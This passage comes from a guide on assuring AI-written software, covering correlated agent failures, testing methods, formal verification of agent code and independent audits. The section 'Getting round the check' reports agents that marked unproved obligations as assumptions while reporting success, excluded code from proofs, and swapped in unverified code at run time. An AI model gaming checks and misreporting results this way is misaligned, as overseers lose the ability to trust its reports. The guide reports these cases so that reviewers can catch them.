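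Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same errors. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

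Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded only that, for this one problem, calculations that assume the versions fail independently overstate how reliable the combined system is. They did not say that using several versions is useless.

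Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On the million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Geometry was again the main cause. One condition asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs, written by different agents and in different languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle this is much larger than the smallest circle containing the points.

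Majority voting among groups of three programs still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469, while the worst group failed on 419.

Nogueira and colleagues ran a broader comparison of twelve models. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed value, 71.8% did. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Telling a model to reason step by step or to be creative barely changed which inputs its programs failed on.

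These experiments compared programs with other programs rather than with tests, and several of the models are now old. But a model writing a test has to work out the right answer, much as it does when writing code. Using a different model to write the tests should therefore reduce the correlation ρ in the formula from the first section, but is unlikely to bring ρ near zero.

### Keeping the tests separate from the code

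A team can do several things to stop one misreading from entering both:

- Write the tests before the code, in a new session that contains the requirements and nothing about the program.
- Use a model from another company for the tests. A new prompt for the same model is a poor substitute.
- Ask someone who knows the clinic's rules for the expected results that matter most. A receptionist can say on which date a particular letter should disappear without reading any code.
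- Clear up the requirements first. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so it makes sense to ask two models to list what is unclear and have the clinic answer.
- Keep some tests where the coding agent can neither read nor edit them, and look closely at any pull request that changes an existing test together with the code it checks.
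- Run every new test on the old code before trusting it.

### Four ways to go beyond hand-picked examples

Property-based testing checks code against a general rule instead of individual examples. For the upload library, the rule could be that after any series of uploads, finished or interrupted, the folder contains only files from finished uploads. A tool generates hundreds of random series, and if one breaks the rule, it looks for a shorter series that also breaks it. This would have been a good way to look for multer's partial files. A one-sentence rule is also easy for someone other than the agent to check.

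Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes or hangs. Many fuzzers make small changes to existing inputs and keep the ones that reach new parts of the code. Nogueira and colleagues used a fuzzer called AFL++ this way to choose their programming problems, but they didn't use its inputs in the final tests, since some might have broken the problems' own rules. (The next section returns to fuzzing, with a program that came with a proof.)

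Differential testing runs a program and a reference implementation on the same inputs and reports every difference. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 tests, yet comparison with a reference on a million inputs exposed failures in 21 of them. The reference can also be an older version of the same program. Qi and colleagues found the 14 unannounced changes by running generated tests on the code before and after each fix. The results differed for 24 of the 30 fixes, but in the other ten cases the difference was intended or harmless, so somebody has to review the differences.

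Static analysis examines code without running it. Simple scanners look for patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as a database query built from user input, and more elaborate ones trace where that input can end up.

| Method | Finds | Misses | Rough cost | When to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property-based testing | Unexpected inputs that break a stated rule | Anything the rules leave out, and rare inputs that the tool never generates | Hours to write good rules, then minutes of computing | Code with clear rules, such as calculations, file handling and permissions |
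| Fuzzing | Crashes, hangs and memory errors | Wrong answers that don't cause a crash, unless the team adds a check for them | About a day to set up, then hours or weeks of machine time | Code that reads files or messages from strangers |
| Comparison with a reference | Any difference from the trusted version on the inputs tried | Mistakes that both versions share, and features that the reference lacks | Low if a reference exists, plus time to sort the differences | Rewrites, translations into another language, and speed-ups |
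| Static analysis | Known kinds of mistake, even in code that no test runs | Misread requirements, and flaws with no recognisable pattern | Minutes per change, plus time lost to false alarms | Every change, as a first filter |

For the upload library, it would be sensible to combine a scan of every change, the rule about leftover files, and a fuzzer for the code that reads incoming requests. A team that asks an agent to make the library faster should also compare the new version with the old one.

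### Code that hides its own failures

Ordinary tests can miss a program that reports success after something has gone wrong. For example, if the disk is full when a patient uploads a letter, the upload library might catch the error, log it and tell the patient that the letter has arrived. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) lists 15 signs of such code. A scanner checks for 13 of them, and a person has to judge the other two.

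1. The program reports success after a critical step has failed.
2. It can lose audit records without anyone noticing.
3. Broad error handlers swallow errors.
4. Fallbacks throughout the code weaken its guarantees.
5. A setting or override can switch off a safeguard.
6. An empty result can mean either "nothing found" or "the search failed".
7. Two versions of the same logic behave differently.*
8. Background tasks run with nothing to supervise them.
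9. Safety checks are looser in development or test environments.
10. The program starts even though part of its setup failed.
11. Decisions depend on settings that can give a different answer each time.
12. Nobody can trace an output back to its source.*
13. The program presents a degraded result as if it were a normal one.
14. There are fewer tests for failures than for successes.
15. The program retries an operation that saves data without preventing it from happening twice.

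Parris ran the scanner on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 from human pull requests, matched by language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the agents' code and 0.242 in the human code, a ratio of 1.8. Agents did worse in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The clearest difference was in swallowed errors, with 263 findings in the agents' files and 185 in the human files. The human files had more unsupervised background tasks.

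Parris built the scanner, its ratings are rules of thumb, and some of what it flags is deliberate. The two groups may also contain different kinds of software. But AI labels are so often missing that some of the "human" files may be AI-written, which could make the measured gap too small. Parris suggests that models learn this habit because people who rate their code during training penalize crashes more than silent errors, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

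The list is useful to reviewers whatever the cause. A team can also test for hidden failures directly by filling the disk, disconnecting the database or cutting off an upload, and then checking that the program reports the failure.

### What scanners miss in C code

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) compared ordinary static analysis with their tool, COBALT, which finds suspicious lines by their pattern. For some types of flaw, COBALT also uses the solver Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions, to look for a value that would cause the failure.

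For example, a C program may reserve memory for n numbers of four bytes each. If it multiplies n by four using 32-bit numbers and n is 1,073,741,825, the result is too large and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and tries to write more than a billion numbers into them.

Five models each answered 50 programming requests, producing 250 programs. The solver confirmed a flaw in 90 of them. Two pattern-matching scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged only two of the 90, both times because of a risky function other than the confirmed flaw. CodeQL, which traces how data moves through a program, flagged none. According to the abstract, six tools together flagged 7.6% of the 250 programs, but the detailed results give that figure for Semgrep and Bandit alone.

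Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, a company built on this method, and their test favoured it. COBALT had found all 90 flaws in the test, so the other tools could get no credit for flaws that it had missed. A solver's answer also proves less than the paper suggests. It shows that some value of n would cause the failure, but another part of the program may keep n small, and on a 64-bit machine the multiplication usually doesn't wrap at that value. Blain and Noiseux did trigger real faults in six of the seven findings they chose to run.

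The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old then, so the number of flaws is weak evidence about code from today's models. The scanner result depends less on the models' age, because a tool that doesn't do the arithmetic will miss this flaw regardless of who or what wrote the code.

Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable, which suggests that a model can find some of its own mistakes when asked. But all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

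A team that ships C code should not count a clean scan as evidence that the memory arithmetic is safe. To check the arithmetic, the team can use a solver-based tool or run a fuzzer on a version of the program built with AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Python and JavaScript manage memory themselves, so for an upload library in either language, memory arithmetic matters much less than what happens when the disk is full.

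## Proving properties of AI-written code

The function `accept` decides whether the clinic's upload library takes a file. Its seven tests catch all eight planted faults that matter, but they cover only seven pairs of file size and free space. Formal verification covers every possible pair. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it.

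### One function and its proof

`accept` rejects files over 50 MB and files that would leave less than 1,000 MB free. The clinic could ask for this guarantee:

if accept(size, free) = True, then size ≤ 50 and free − size ≥ 1000

The function reaches its last line, `return True`, only after getting past two conditions. It gets past `size > 50` only if the size is at most 50, and past `free - size < 1000` only if at least 1,000 MB would remain. This proof doesn't depend on particular values of `size` or `free`, so it holds for all of them.

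People make mistakes in long proofs, so a program checks each proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Other tools, such as GNATprove for Ada and Verus for Rust, turn the code and its specification into statements to prove, called proof obligations, and pass them to a solver like Z3. For `accept`, the solver checks whether any values make the function return True while the size is over 50 or too little space remains. If it proves that there are none, the tool accepts the function. Both kinds of tool work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code and the proof.

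If the whole function were replaced with `return False`, it would meet the specification for every input, because it would never return True. The tool would accept it, and the clinic would have a formally verified library that rejects every letter.

A stronger specification rules this out by changing "if" to "if and only if", which requires the function to accept every file that fits. But if the agent misreads the limit and puts the same wrong number in both the code and the specification, the error can get past a proof as easily as past the tests. The guarantee also covers only one call at a time. Suppose 1,045 MB are free and two 30 MB files arrive together. Either file alone would leave 1,015 MB, so the function accepts both, and the disk ends up with 985 MB free.

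### How much can agents prove?

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification. The agents, which used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and specifications, ran GNATprove, and revised their work until it passed. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, gave general directions and reviewed the specifications. The software includes encryption methods, some meant to resist quantum computers, and the protocols TLS and SSH, which protect connections between computers. It has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. About a tenth of those obligations belong to a data structure that a person wrote.

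The proofs cover much more for some parts than for others. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right result. For TLS, SSH and all the quantum-resistant methods, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, meaning that the program never overflows a number, reads outside its memory or uses an unset value. A buyer who hears that a TLS program is "formally verified" could easily expect a proof that it also computes the right result.

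*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can prove that the code for a whole repository meets all its specifications. It uses 43 projects translated into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from other verification languages, with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove that they met every specification. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved them all, because the code could still violate any specification left unproved.

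| Agent | Projects fully proved | Specifications proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 47% |

Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even in a second version of the test that supplied working code and required only the proofs. Today's leading models are newer and may do better. The two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have helped them.

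One of the ten is a savings box on a blockchain. All the agents proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications. These 17 describe single operations, such as the rule that paying in a negative amount fails. None of the agents proved the other six, which describe what stays true after any series of operations. The clinic's rule is of this harder kind, because only finished uploads may remain in the folder, whatever operations came before.

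### Proving the wrong thing

FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant methods in Philipp's collection, comes in several sizes, and the larger ones pack more bits of a message into each number. The agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the error.

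Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so GNATprove did not have to prove the standard's rule about bits. A person would have had to notice the gap by comparing the specification with the standard.

In the SSH program, the agent swapped two of the values that each side uses to calculate its encryption keys. Again every proof passed, and the connection opened normally because the opening steps don't use those keys. The first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the standard implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, because both would have made the same swap.

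Specifications can also be impossible to satisfy. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was false or that two of them conflicted, which exposed 38 defects that had survived human review. For example, one specification required a decoding function to recognise `=` as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included `=`. Ye and colleagues corrected all 38 defects before scoring the agents. The method can't find a specification that is too weak, because code can still satisfy it, sometimes with just `return False`.

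Something similar happened with a library that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original uses a fast but intricate method, and no agent could prove that it always finds the lowest cost. The specifications didn't mention speed, and when the agents were free to write the code themselves, three of the four wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and proved it correct. With 20 workers there are 2.4 × 10^18 assignments, so a computer that tries a billion a second would need 77 years.

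### Getting round the check

Agents also pass by turning off parts of the check. When an agent in Philipp's SPARK study couldn't prove some obligations, it marked them as assumptions, which GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it in the agent's instructions. The agent later excluded whole pieces of code from the proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network communication, has to stay outside the proof.

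In a cleverer case, found while Ye and colleagues were building their benchmark, an agent's proof did not cover the code that ran. The task was to find the length of the shortest route through a network. The agent defined its function as "whatever answer satisfies the specification", which made the proof trivial but gave the computer no way to calculate the answer. It then used a Lean feature that substitutes other code when the program runs. That code was an ordinary route-finding method, and its answers matched the reference on 20,440 test networks. The program may well have been correct, but the proof did not establish that. The benchmark now rejects any submission that uses this feature in its functions.

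A reviewer can find the assumptions and exclusions by searching for the keywords that introduce them, and should ask for a justification of each one. This is much less work than reading the proofs.

### What a proof takes for granted

The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without proving it. For the SPARK collection, it includes GNATprove, the solvers GNATprove uses, and the compiler, which could introduce an error when turning the verified source code into the program that runs.

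If a solver finds values that break a specification, anyone can put them into the function and see. If it reports that there are none, there is nothing to look at. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, therefore had solvers produce a certificate, a list of steps that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a solver reports that no true-or-false values of x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

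1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two steps and names the conditions used in each. Step 5 concludes from conditions 1 and 2 that x must be true. If x were false, y would have to be true to satisfy condition 1, but that would violate condition 2. Step 6 derives a contradiction from step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, y must be true to satisfy condition 3, but that violates condition 4. The checker follows the steps without searching, so it can be small enough to verify.

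Claude models, mostly Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for these checkers, including about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person reviewed the specifications but not the code. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, one generated from Isabelle and one written in Rust and verified with Verus. Verus sent 3,726 queries to Z3 while verifying 20 Rust packages, and the checkers confirmed every answer. Checking the answers took about as long as the original verification. Three of the packages were the checkers themselves and the other 17 were the project's own examples, so it isn't clear how many answers the method could confirm for code from outside the project.

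The effort seems justified, because the project also found flaws in five solvers, including Z3, that made them wrongly report that no such values existed. None of these flaws affected the confirmed answers.

In a test with planted defects, the checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had gaps. A scanner for hidden assumptions missed one in a file type it didn't read, and agents could change protected specifications with ordinary shell commands. Philipp fixed these gaps, but the repeat test used the same defects the fixes were written for. One specification, for translating code into solver questions, failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own tool reported full success each time. In the fourth failure, a reviewer produced a false proof that passed the whole chain.

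Much still has to be trusted, including the Isabelle kernel, the compilers and the part of Verus that reads Rust code. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part that let Verus accept a false statement. The main theorem about the checkers guarantees only that whatever they accept is right. A checker that secretly rejected some valid certificates would still satisfy it, just as `return False` satisfies the clinic's first specification.

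### A verified zlib with two bugs

zlib is a compression library that a huge number of programs contain. In early 2026, Claude agents rewrote it in Lean with very little human guidance. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. The AI first wrote a clear, readable version, which then passed the original library's tests. Next it proved theorems about this version, and it was still working on a faster one with a proof that the two always agree. The main theorem is:

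if data is smaller than 1 GB, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem holds for every file within the 1 GB limit and every compression level, but it gives no guarantee for a 2 GB scan. The AI needed some upper bound to finish the proof and chose one that was large enough. The limit doesn't come from zlib.

The theorem alone does not prove that the code compresses anything, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. This is why the tests against the original library matter. The theorem also covers only data that `compress` produced, not the damaged or forged files an attacker would send.

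In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip, a formally verified version of the zlib library. The researcher removed all theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't know it was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in the original zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified application code.

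This is strong evidence that the code is memory-safe, but much of that safety comes from Lean itself, which prevents most memory errors. The runs do not show that the output was always right, because the fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors.

The agent found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files and about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser used that number without checking it. When given a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes, the program tried to allocate more memory than the machine had and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first checks the recorded size against the file.

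The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. It was an overflow like the one in the previous section's C example. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and if n is 2^64 − 1, that sum wraps around to 23. A 156-byte ZIP file could also trigger this bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. No theorem about lean-zip could have exposed it, because all such theorems assume that the runtime works.

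A size check in the parser would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip. If the clinic used the library to open archives from patients, the part without theorems would be the most urgent to examine.

### Do more checkers help?

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a way to make Lean accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof ran through `native_decide`, a shortcut that answers a question by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts a piece out of a text, where the compiled code disagreed with the definition Lean uses in proofs. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Lean could then prove that an empty text equals a non-empty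 one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem behind it within about three hours and the disagreement within five days. Listing the proof's axioms, the statements it takes as given, would have revealed an extra one from `native_decide`. Ye and colleagues had already rejected such proofs in their benchmark, even when the claims were true.

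A second kernel would not necessarily have helped here, since every kernel accepts axioms without proof unless someone tells it which ones to allow. It does help catch bugs in the kernel itself. Anyone can write a kernel for Lean, and when two kernels disagree, at least one has a bug. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers in November 2026, though several are variants of the same program. The official kernel and nanoda, a well-known independent kernel written in Rust, both rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs. Those tests can only contain tricks that people have thought of. Some checkers are also less independent than others. For example, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, probably shares some of its bugs.

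Two kernels can both accept a false proof even when their bugs are unrelated. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI help. It passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers explained in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the proof used a different bug in each. The official kernel skipped a check on one expression, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted that same expression. The first section's formula for faults that get past two checks covers accidental faults, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and build one proof that uses both.

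The current version of nanoda already had a fix for its bug, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the false proof. Lean (2026) released a fix for the official kernel on 28 July, and its August release notes list several more kernel bugs. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had such bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

Both human readers and Claude could see that the Collatz proof relied on a cheat. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* has bet that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. For a software buyer, a bad specification is probably still a more common danger than a false proof, and checking the proof with more kernels will not reveal it.

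### Will proof become routine?

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI could make it practical to prove more software correct. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, bugs cost less than a proof on that scale. AI could change this because it can write the proofs, and its mistakes do no harm if the proof checker rejects them. Kleppmann expects that programmers will eventually stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read compiler output.

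De Moura agrees and argues that proof could even speed up development by replacing months of testing. He also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input, whereas an AI can tailor its code to pass a fixed set of tests. As Lean's architect, he has an interest in its success.

The new evidence on human time and cost supports them, though it is thin. In the SPARK study, a junior developer needed about six weeks to produce a version of FrodoKEM with the same kind of proof, while Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents. Using the agents therefore took a fortieth of the human time, or a twentieth if Philipp's review and preparation count as well. This is a single comparison, which he calls illustrative only. The best agent on *Vero* cost about $106 for each project it finished, including the money spent on projects it didn't finish, although Ye and colleagues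 had to estimate part of that sum.

People still have to write the specifications, though Kleppmann argues that this is much quicker than writing a proof used to be. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that the fast program always gives the same result. This would suit the clinic's rule about deleting letters after 30 working days. The slow program could step through the calendar one day at a time, skipping weekends and holidays, and a receptionist could check its results for a few dates. The proof wouldn't show whether the clinic is legally allowed to delete the letters.

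Some properties cannot be stated formally. Philipp's agents also built a chat program, and he notes that no proof obligation can express whether its screens look right or respond smoothly. Other properties can be stated but are hard to prove with ordinary tools. For example, a program can compute the right result and still reveal a secret key through tiny differences in how long it takes. Philipp tested for such leaks but did not prove their absence, which De Moura says will need specialised languages.

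The trusted base can fail as well. Kumar got an invalid proof past the checker less than eight months after Kleppmann wrote that this was "virtually impossible". De Moura's claim about gaming holds only if the specification is strong, the checker is sound and the proof is about the code that runs. Agents have got round the first and third conditions, and Kumar's proof got round the second.

Kleppmann and de Moura seem right that proof is becoming practical, at least for small pieces of code with clear rules. For the upload library, it would make sense to prove that files never land outside their folder and that no series of uploads leaves a partial file behind. Proving the whole booking service correct would first require a full statement of what "correct" means for it, which nobody has. A team that stops reading its verified code could also ship something like the assignment program that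 needs 77 years to run.

### Questions to ask about a "formally verified" label

- What exactly did you prove, in one plain sentence? Is it that the program gives the right answer, or only that it doesn't crash?
- Which parts of the release have no theorem, and do any of them read data from strangers?
- What conditions does the theorem carry, such as a maximum file size? Does our use stay within them?
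- Could a useless program meet the same specification? Has anyone tried to write one?
- Who wrote the specification, and who compared it with the standard or with what we asked for?
- Which assumptions, extra axioms and excluded pieces of code does the proof contain, and why is each one there?
- Is the function you proved the one that runs, or does something replace it in the finished program?
- Which versions of the checker did you use? Did an independent one, also up to date, accept the proof?
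- What did you find when you tested and fuzzed the finished program, with its compiler and runtime?
- Which properties did you leave to testing, for example speed, memory use and timing leaks?
- Do you run the proof again for every release, and what happens if it fails on the day you need to ship?

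## Commissioning and reading an independent audit

Everything in the clinic's file so far comes from its supplier, which chose the tests, wrote the specifications and kept the review records. An independent audit is done by people who did not build the software and who lose nothing by finding fault with it.

### Four products with similar names

A supplier that calls its software "audited" may mean any of four things.

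| Product | Who looks at what | What a reader may conclude | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code security audit | Outside specialists read the source code of a named version and test parts of it | Specialists searched these parts for this long and found these flaws | Flaws outside the scope, flaws they missed, and later versions |
| Penetration test | Outside specialists attack the running system, often without its source code | With this access and this much time, they got in by these routes or failed to get in | Routes that need more time, inside knowledge or a very unusual input |
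| Controls audit (SOC 2, ISO 27001) | An accounting firm or certification body examines how the company manages access, changes and incidents | The company has certain procedures and, in some reports, followed them for a stated period | Whether the code is right |
| Badge from tool settings | A scanner checks the code against thresholds that the supplier's own staff switched on | The scanned version met those thresholds | Anything the scanner has no rule for, and whether a person ever looked |

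In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the company's controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed those controls over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company runs a system for managing its information-security risks. Either audit may establish that a second person approved every change to the booking service, but the approved code could still contain an error in the function that checks who is asking for a record.

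SonarSource's *Assuring your AI code* describes how to earn the AI Code Assurance badge. The customer labels a project as containing AI code, applies a quality gate (a set of thresholds that the scan must meet), and may then publish the badge on its website. The company promises "confidence that your AI-generated code is being reviewed", but the review is an automated scan that the customer configured. The badge still has some value, because a team that scans every change will catch some known mistakes early.

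### Choosing the question, the scope and the version

The clinic could ask an audit firm to find whatever it can in ten days. That suits a first audit, when nobody knows where the weak parts are, but if the auditors find little, the clinic still has no answer to any particular question. The clinic could instead ask for a check against a published list of requirements, which lets it compare suppliers but misses anything not on the list. Or it could ask the auditors to test its own claim that a logged-in patient cannot see another patient's record in release 3.4.1 with the supplier's configuration. This third option is the most useful for an assurance case, and the contract can reserve two of the ten days for anything the auditors find suspicious.

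Budget often determines an audit's scope. In 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that a limited budget confined the work to the most critical parts. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organised the audit, lists 11 code-review tasks, three more that the PHP team requested and five on cryptography.

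Quarkslab also audited PHP's documentation. The firm spent ten working days on it and reported 81 security-relevant findings, according to OSTIF. Someone told only that "Quarkslab audited PHP" can't tell whether the audit covered the code or the documentation.

The contract should name the commit and hash of the release to be audited, and include the release's settings and database rules in the scope. Coding agents can make the audited version out of date within weeks. If agents have since rewritten 9,000 of the booking service's 60,000 lines, the audit covers at most 85% of the current code, and possibly less, because the new lines can call the old ones in ways that nobody considered. The supplier can commission an audit of every major release, or commission one audit and then pay for a shorter review of the changes. The review is cheaper and usually enough, unless the changes affect the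 code that controls who can see what data.

### Who pays, and what may the auditors see?

The Sovereign Tech Fund paid for the PHP audit, and OSTIF hired Quarkslab to carry it out (Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues, 2025). The PHP developers therefore could not withhold the auditors' fee if they disliked the result.

Commercial suppliers usually pay for their own audits. The supplier can grant access on the first day, and one audit serves all its customers, but it can also pick a lenient firm and direct it to the safest code. A buyer who pays can choose the firm and what it examines, but needs the supplier's consent to see the source, and the next customer may have to pay for the same work again. As a reasonable compromise, the clinic could let the supplier pay but choose the firm itself and receive the full report.

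The audited party normally sees a draft of the report. The version history in Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues (2025), *PHP-SRC audit*, lists one set of minor updates after comments from OSTIF and another after comments from the PHP Foundation. Such comments can correct factual mistakes, but they also give a supplier the chance to bargain over a severity rating, so a buyer should ask what changed between the draft and the final report.

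Auditors who get only a login are in the position of a real attacker, and they test the configuration that patients use. But they can spend days working out what they could learn from the source code in minutes. For the clinic's claim, the auditors need the source, the configuration and someone at the supplier who answers questions. With agent-written code they should also get the session transcripts, though perhaps not on the first day. An agent may confidently describe a function as safe in its comments, and an auditor who has read them may look less hard. The researcher who attacked lean-zip removed its documentation for a similar reason.

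### The work and the report

Quarkslab's auditors first studied the project and wrote a threat model separate from the PHP Foundation's. They then read code, reviewed the project's tooling, tested the running program and examined the cryptography. Writing a new threat model takes time that could go into reading code, but auditors who reuse the supplier's model also adopt its exclusions. For the upload library, those exclusions would have kept them from testing a connection cut halfway through a file.

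A usable report lists the exact version audited, the people who did the work, their methods and the number of person-days. For each finding, it gives a severity, the reason for that severity and a way to reproduce the finding. It also lists the parts that nobody examined. Quarkslab (2025) limits its documentation report to results obtained "within the duration of the audit and on the specified scope". Such sentences define what the auditors are vouching for, though readers tend to skip them.

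The public version of an audit may omit details that are in the full one. Loayza Meneses and colleagues finished the first version of their report in September 2024, and in February 2025 they removed details of security issues that still lacked fixes. Removing such details protects users, but a buyer under a confidentiality agreement should still ask for the complete text.

### How to read "no critical findings"

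Suppose the booking service's audit took ten person-days and ended with no critical findings. If the auditors read for six hours a day, they had 60 hours for 60,000 lines, or 3.6 seconds a line, with no time left for testing. They must have read some parts closely and skipped others, and the clinic needs to know whether they read the record-access code.

Let q be the chance, before the audit, that the release contains a critical flaw, and d the chance that this audit would find such a flaw if there is one. After a clean report, the chance that a critical flaw remains is:

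q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If the chance that the product has the flaw (q) is 30% and the chance that the audit would find it (d) is 50%, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 18%. If the scope left out half the places where the flaw could be, d drops to 25% and the chance of a flaw only falls to 24%. A thorough audit with d at 90% would lower it to 4%. Nobody knows the true values of q and d for a real product, but the formula shows why one clean report can be much stronger evidence than another.

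Calendar time is a poor guide to effort. The PHP audit lasted almost two months, and its report names four authors. The audit could have taken about 40 person-days if one of them worked at a time, or 160 if all four worked on it full time.

Severity ratings are also judgements. A comparison on Openwall (2025), a site that hosts a security mailing list, shows that two published summaries of the PHP audit give different counts. Quarkslab counted two high-severity and six medium-severity issues, while the PHP Foundation counted three high-severity and five medium-severity issues. The difference would matter to a buyer whose contract forbids high-severity findings.

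Auditors can also find a flaw without recognising how serious it is. In 2020 someone reported that certain long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. Quarkslab's auditors found the same problem in 2024. According to *php2shell*, an account by the security firm Calif, it stayed unfixed because nobody had proved that an attacker could exploit it. In August 2026 Calif used this kind of memory failure to take control of PHP servers. "No critical findings" can therefore mean that the auditors saw a serious flaw but lacked a reason or the time to investigate it further.

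### Fixes and the retest

After the report, someone has to decide what happens to each finding. The supplier may fix it, accept the risk, or dispute that it is a flaw. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person on the team reads every incoming report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. That is a sound rule for a supplier too, but failing to reproduce an attack is a weak reason to close a finding. When the finding is a memory error in code that strangers can reach, fixing it is often less work than waiting for proof.

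The retest checks the fixed version. A supplier can rerun the auditors' attack on its own, which costs almost nothing but only covers that one attack. Auditors who retest can also try variations, which matters because there are often several ways to reach the same mistake. Calif kept looking after its first working attack on PHP and found two better ones.

PHP's developers released fixes for the critical flaws on 21 October 2026, with help from several security companies. Less than a month later, they patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix in the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Even a fix under that much scrutiny can be incomplete, so a buyer shouldn't accept "all findings resolved" without a retest report that names the new version.

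### Outside reviews of software written by AI

Few published audits of AI-written products state their effort in person-days. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who had an AI agent build an app and then attacked it, or who examined a live site uninvited.

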